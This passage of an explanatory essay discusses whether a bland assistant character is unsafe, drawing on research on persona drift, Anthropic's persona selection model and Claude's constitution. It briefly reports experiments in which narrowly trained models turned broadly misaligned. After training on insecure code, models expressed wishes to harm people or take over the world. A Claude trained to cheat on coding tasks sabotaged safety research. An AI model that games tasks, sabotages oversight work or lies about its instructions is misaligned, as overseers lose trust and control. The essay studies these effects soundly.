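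The researchers found a way to limit drift. When a model's activations moved too far from their usual range along the axis, the researchers pushed them back. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. The adjusted models still offered emotional support, but they encouraged lonely users to talk to other people. None of the four tests measured humor, so the method might make a model duller without affecting its scores.

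In at least one case, a small amount of training aimed at a single trait was also enough to fix one kind of instability. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models expressed much more distress after post-training, while two other model families expressed less. Preference training on 280 pairs of answers cut Gemma's highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% without affecting its capabilities.

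### The argument that a thin character is unsafe

Some developers think blandness can be a safety problem. In a 2024 post on Claude's character, Anthropic argued that people don't admire someone merely for avoiding harm, and said it had trained Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It presented this training as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims and values people intend, and not just as a way to make the product more appealing.

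The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 applies the idea to defensive habits. Suppose a company trains an assistant to recommend professional help whenever an emotional subject comes up, even when that doesn't serve the person. Anthropic worries that the assistant will learn a broader lesson, to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. That could then affect its answers on other subjects.

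A month later, Anthropic gave a theory of how this might happen in its account of the persona selection model. In this theory, post-training refines a single character, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about who that character is. If the Assistant gives a certain answer in an example, training makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it.

An assistant asked about a secret system prompt could say that it can't discuss its instructions, or that it doesn't know of any. Both answers protect the secret, but the second is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on it will produce a character more willing to lie about other things. By the same logic, an assistant trained to say "I'd rather not take a side" should turn out more honest than one trained to say it has no opinions when its answers consistently favor one side.

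The theory raises a similar doubt about training an assistant to deny having emotions. Models learn from human writing, in which people who say they feel nothing are often hiding something. Anthropic warns that such training could produce a character that conceals its feelings instead of one that has none. It doesn't claim to know whether models have emotions and leaves open which way of handling emotional language is best.

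nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, approached the problem through the history of the assistant character. The blogger argued that developers invented the character without saying much about who it was. They wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those words don't settle what it cares about or why it behaves as it does. A model has to fill the gap with something, and one source is what people write about chatbots, including stories in which AI turns against its makers. On this view, a company that keeps an assistant's character thin leaves more of it to chance.

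One reader, who posts as evhub, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that writing about the dangers of AI does much to shape later models, because post-training influences them far more. If that is right, a company can correct much of what a model picks up from such writing in post-training, but it would still have to decide what to replace it with.

### What supports that argument

The best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Researchers cited by Anthropic trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, describes a similar result. After Claude was trained to cheat on coding tasks, it sabotaged safety research and spoke of wanting world domination.

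In a variation on the experiment, the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, and the same answers no longer made the model broadly malicious. This makes it less likely that bad code damages a model in some general way. Writing insecure code on request is consistent with a helpful character, while slipping it in unasked suggests a malicious one. Anthropic compares this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

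In another experiment, Tice and colleagues changed the text a model was trained on before post-training. The resulting assistant behaved better when that text included more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems, and worse when it included more descriptions of malign ones. This supports the idea that an assistant's character depends partly on the examples available to it. Anthropic describes its constitution as an attempt to supply a new example, since fiction offers few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory.

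However, these experiments all tested harmful behavior or descriptions of AI, not blandness. A dull answer about train times is not a sign of bad character in the way that insecure code or cheating is. The prediction that evasive training generalizes badly follows from the theory, and Anthropic's researchers say they are unsure how complete the theory is. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to find the argument attractive, because it sells an assistant known partly for its personality.

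The cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained at Oxford are mild evidence on the other side, since they were concise and emotionally neutral and their accuracy held up. But those models were direct, and the argument is about evasion. A plain assistant can be frank, and a chatty one can still be evasive. If Anthropic's theory is right, evasion is the worrying habit, and a company could remove every joke from its assistant without encouraging it.

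Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by training one copy of a model to claim that it has no view on contested questions and another to say that its developer has asked it not to share one. They could then compare how honest the two copies were about unrelated matters, such as whether they had finished a task. If the first copy lied more often, companies would have a safety reason to drop the bland claim that their assistants have no view.

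### Steady without being dull

A stable character doesn't have to be bland, because an assistant can be consistent without answering everyone in the same way. Brennan and Cheong point out that a warm assistant should respond differently to a grieving person than to someone planning a trip. The pattern should stay the same, so that the assistant is gentle with grief every time. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar point by comparing Claude to an actor, who can change manner between parts while keeping the same values and personality.

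The models that Lu and colleagues studied also differed in how plain they were. The traits closest to Gemma's usual character included "calm" and "methodical", while those closest to Llama's included "generous" and "supportive". Among the commercial assistants that Findeis and colleagues tested, Claude's humor scores rose from version to version, which shows that Anthropic's emphasis on a steady character hasn't kept it from being funny. The tests didn't measure safety, so they can't show whether Claude became less safe as it became funnier.

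Plainness does have a practical advantage: an assistant that never jokes won't joke with someone who is suicidal. A company with little time for testing may prefer not to rely on its model to judge when a joke is appropriate. This is a stronger reason for caution in an app for people in distress than in one for planning holidays, and a weaker one for companies that can afford thorough tests. Those companies could train a witty and a plain version of the same model, put both through long conversations like those that Keeman and Keeman scripted, and have clinicians score the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
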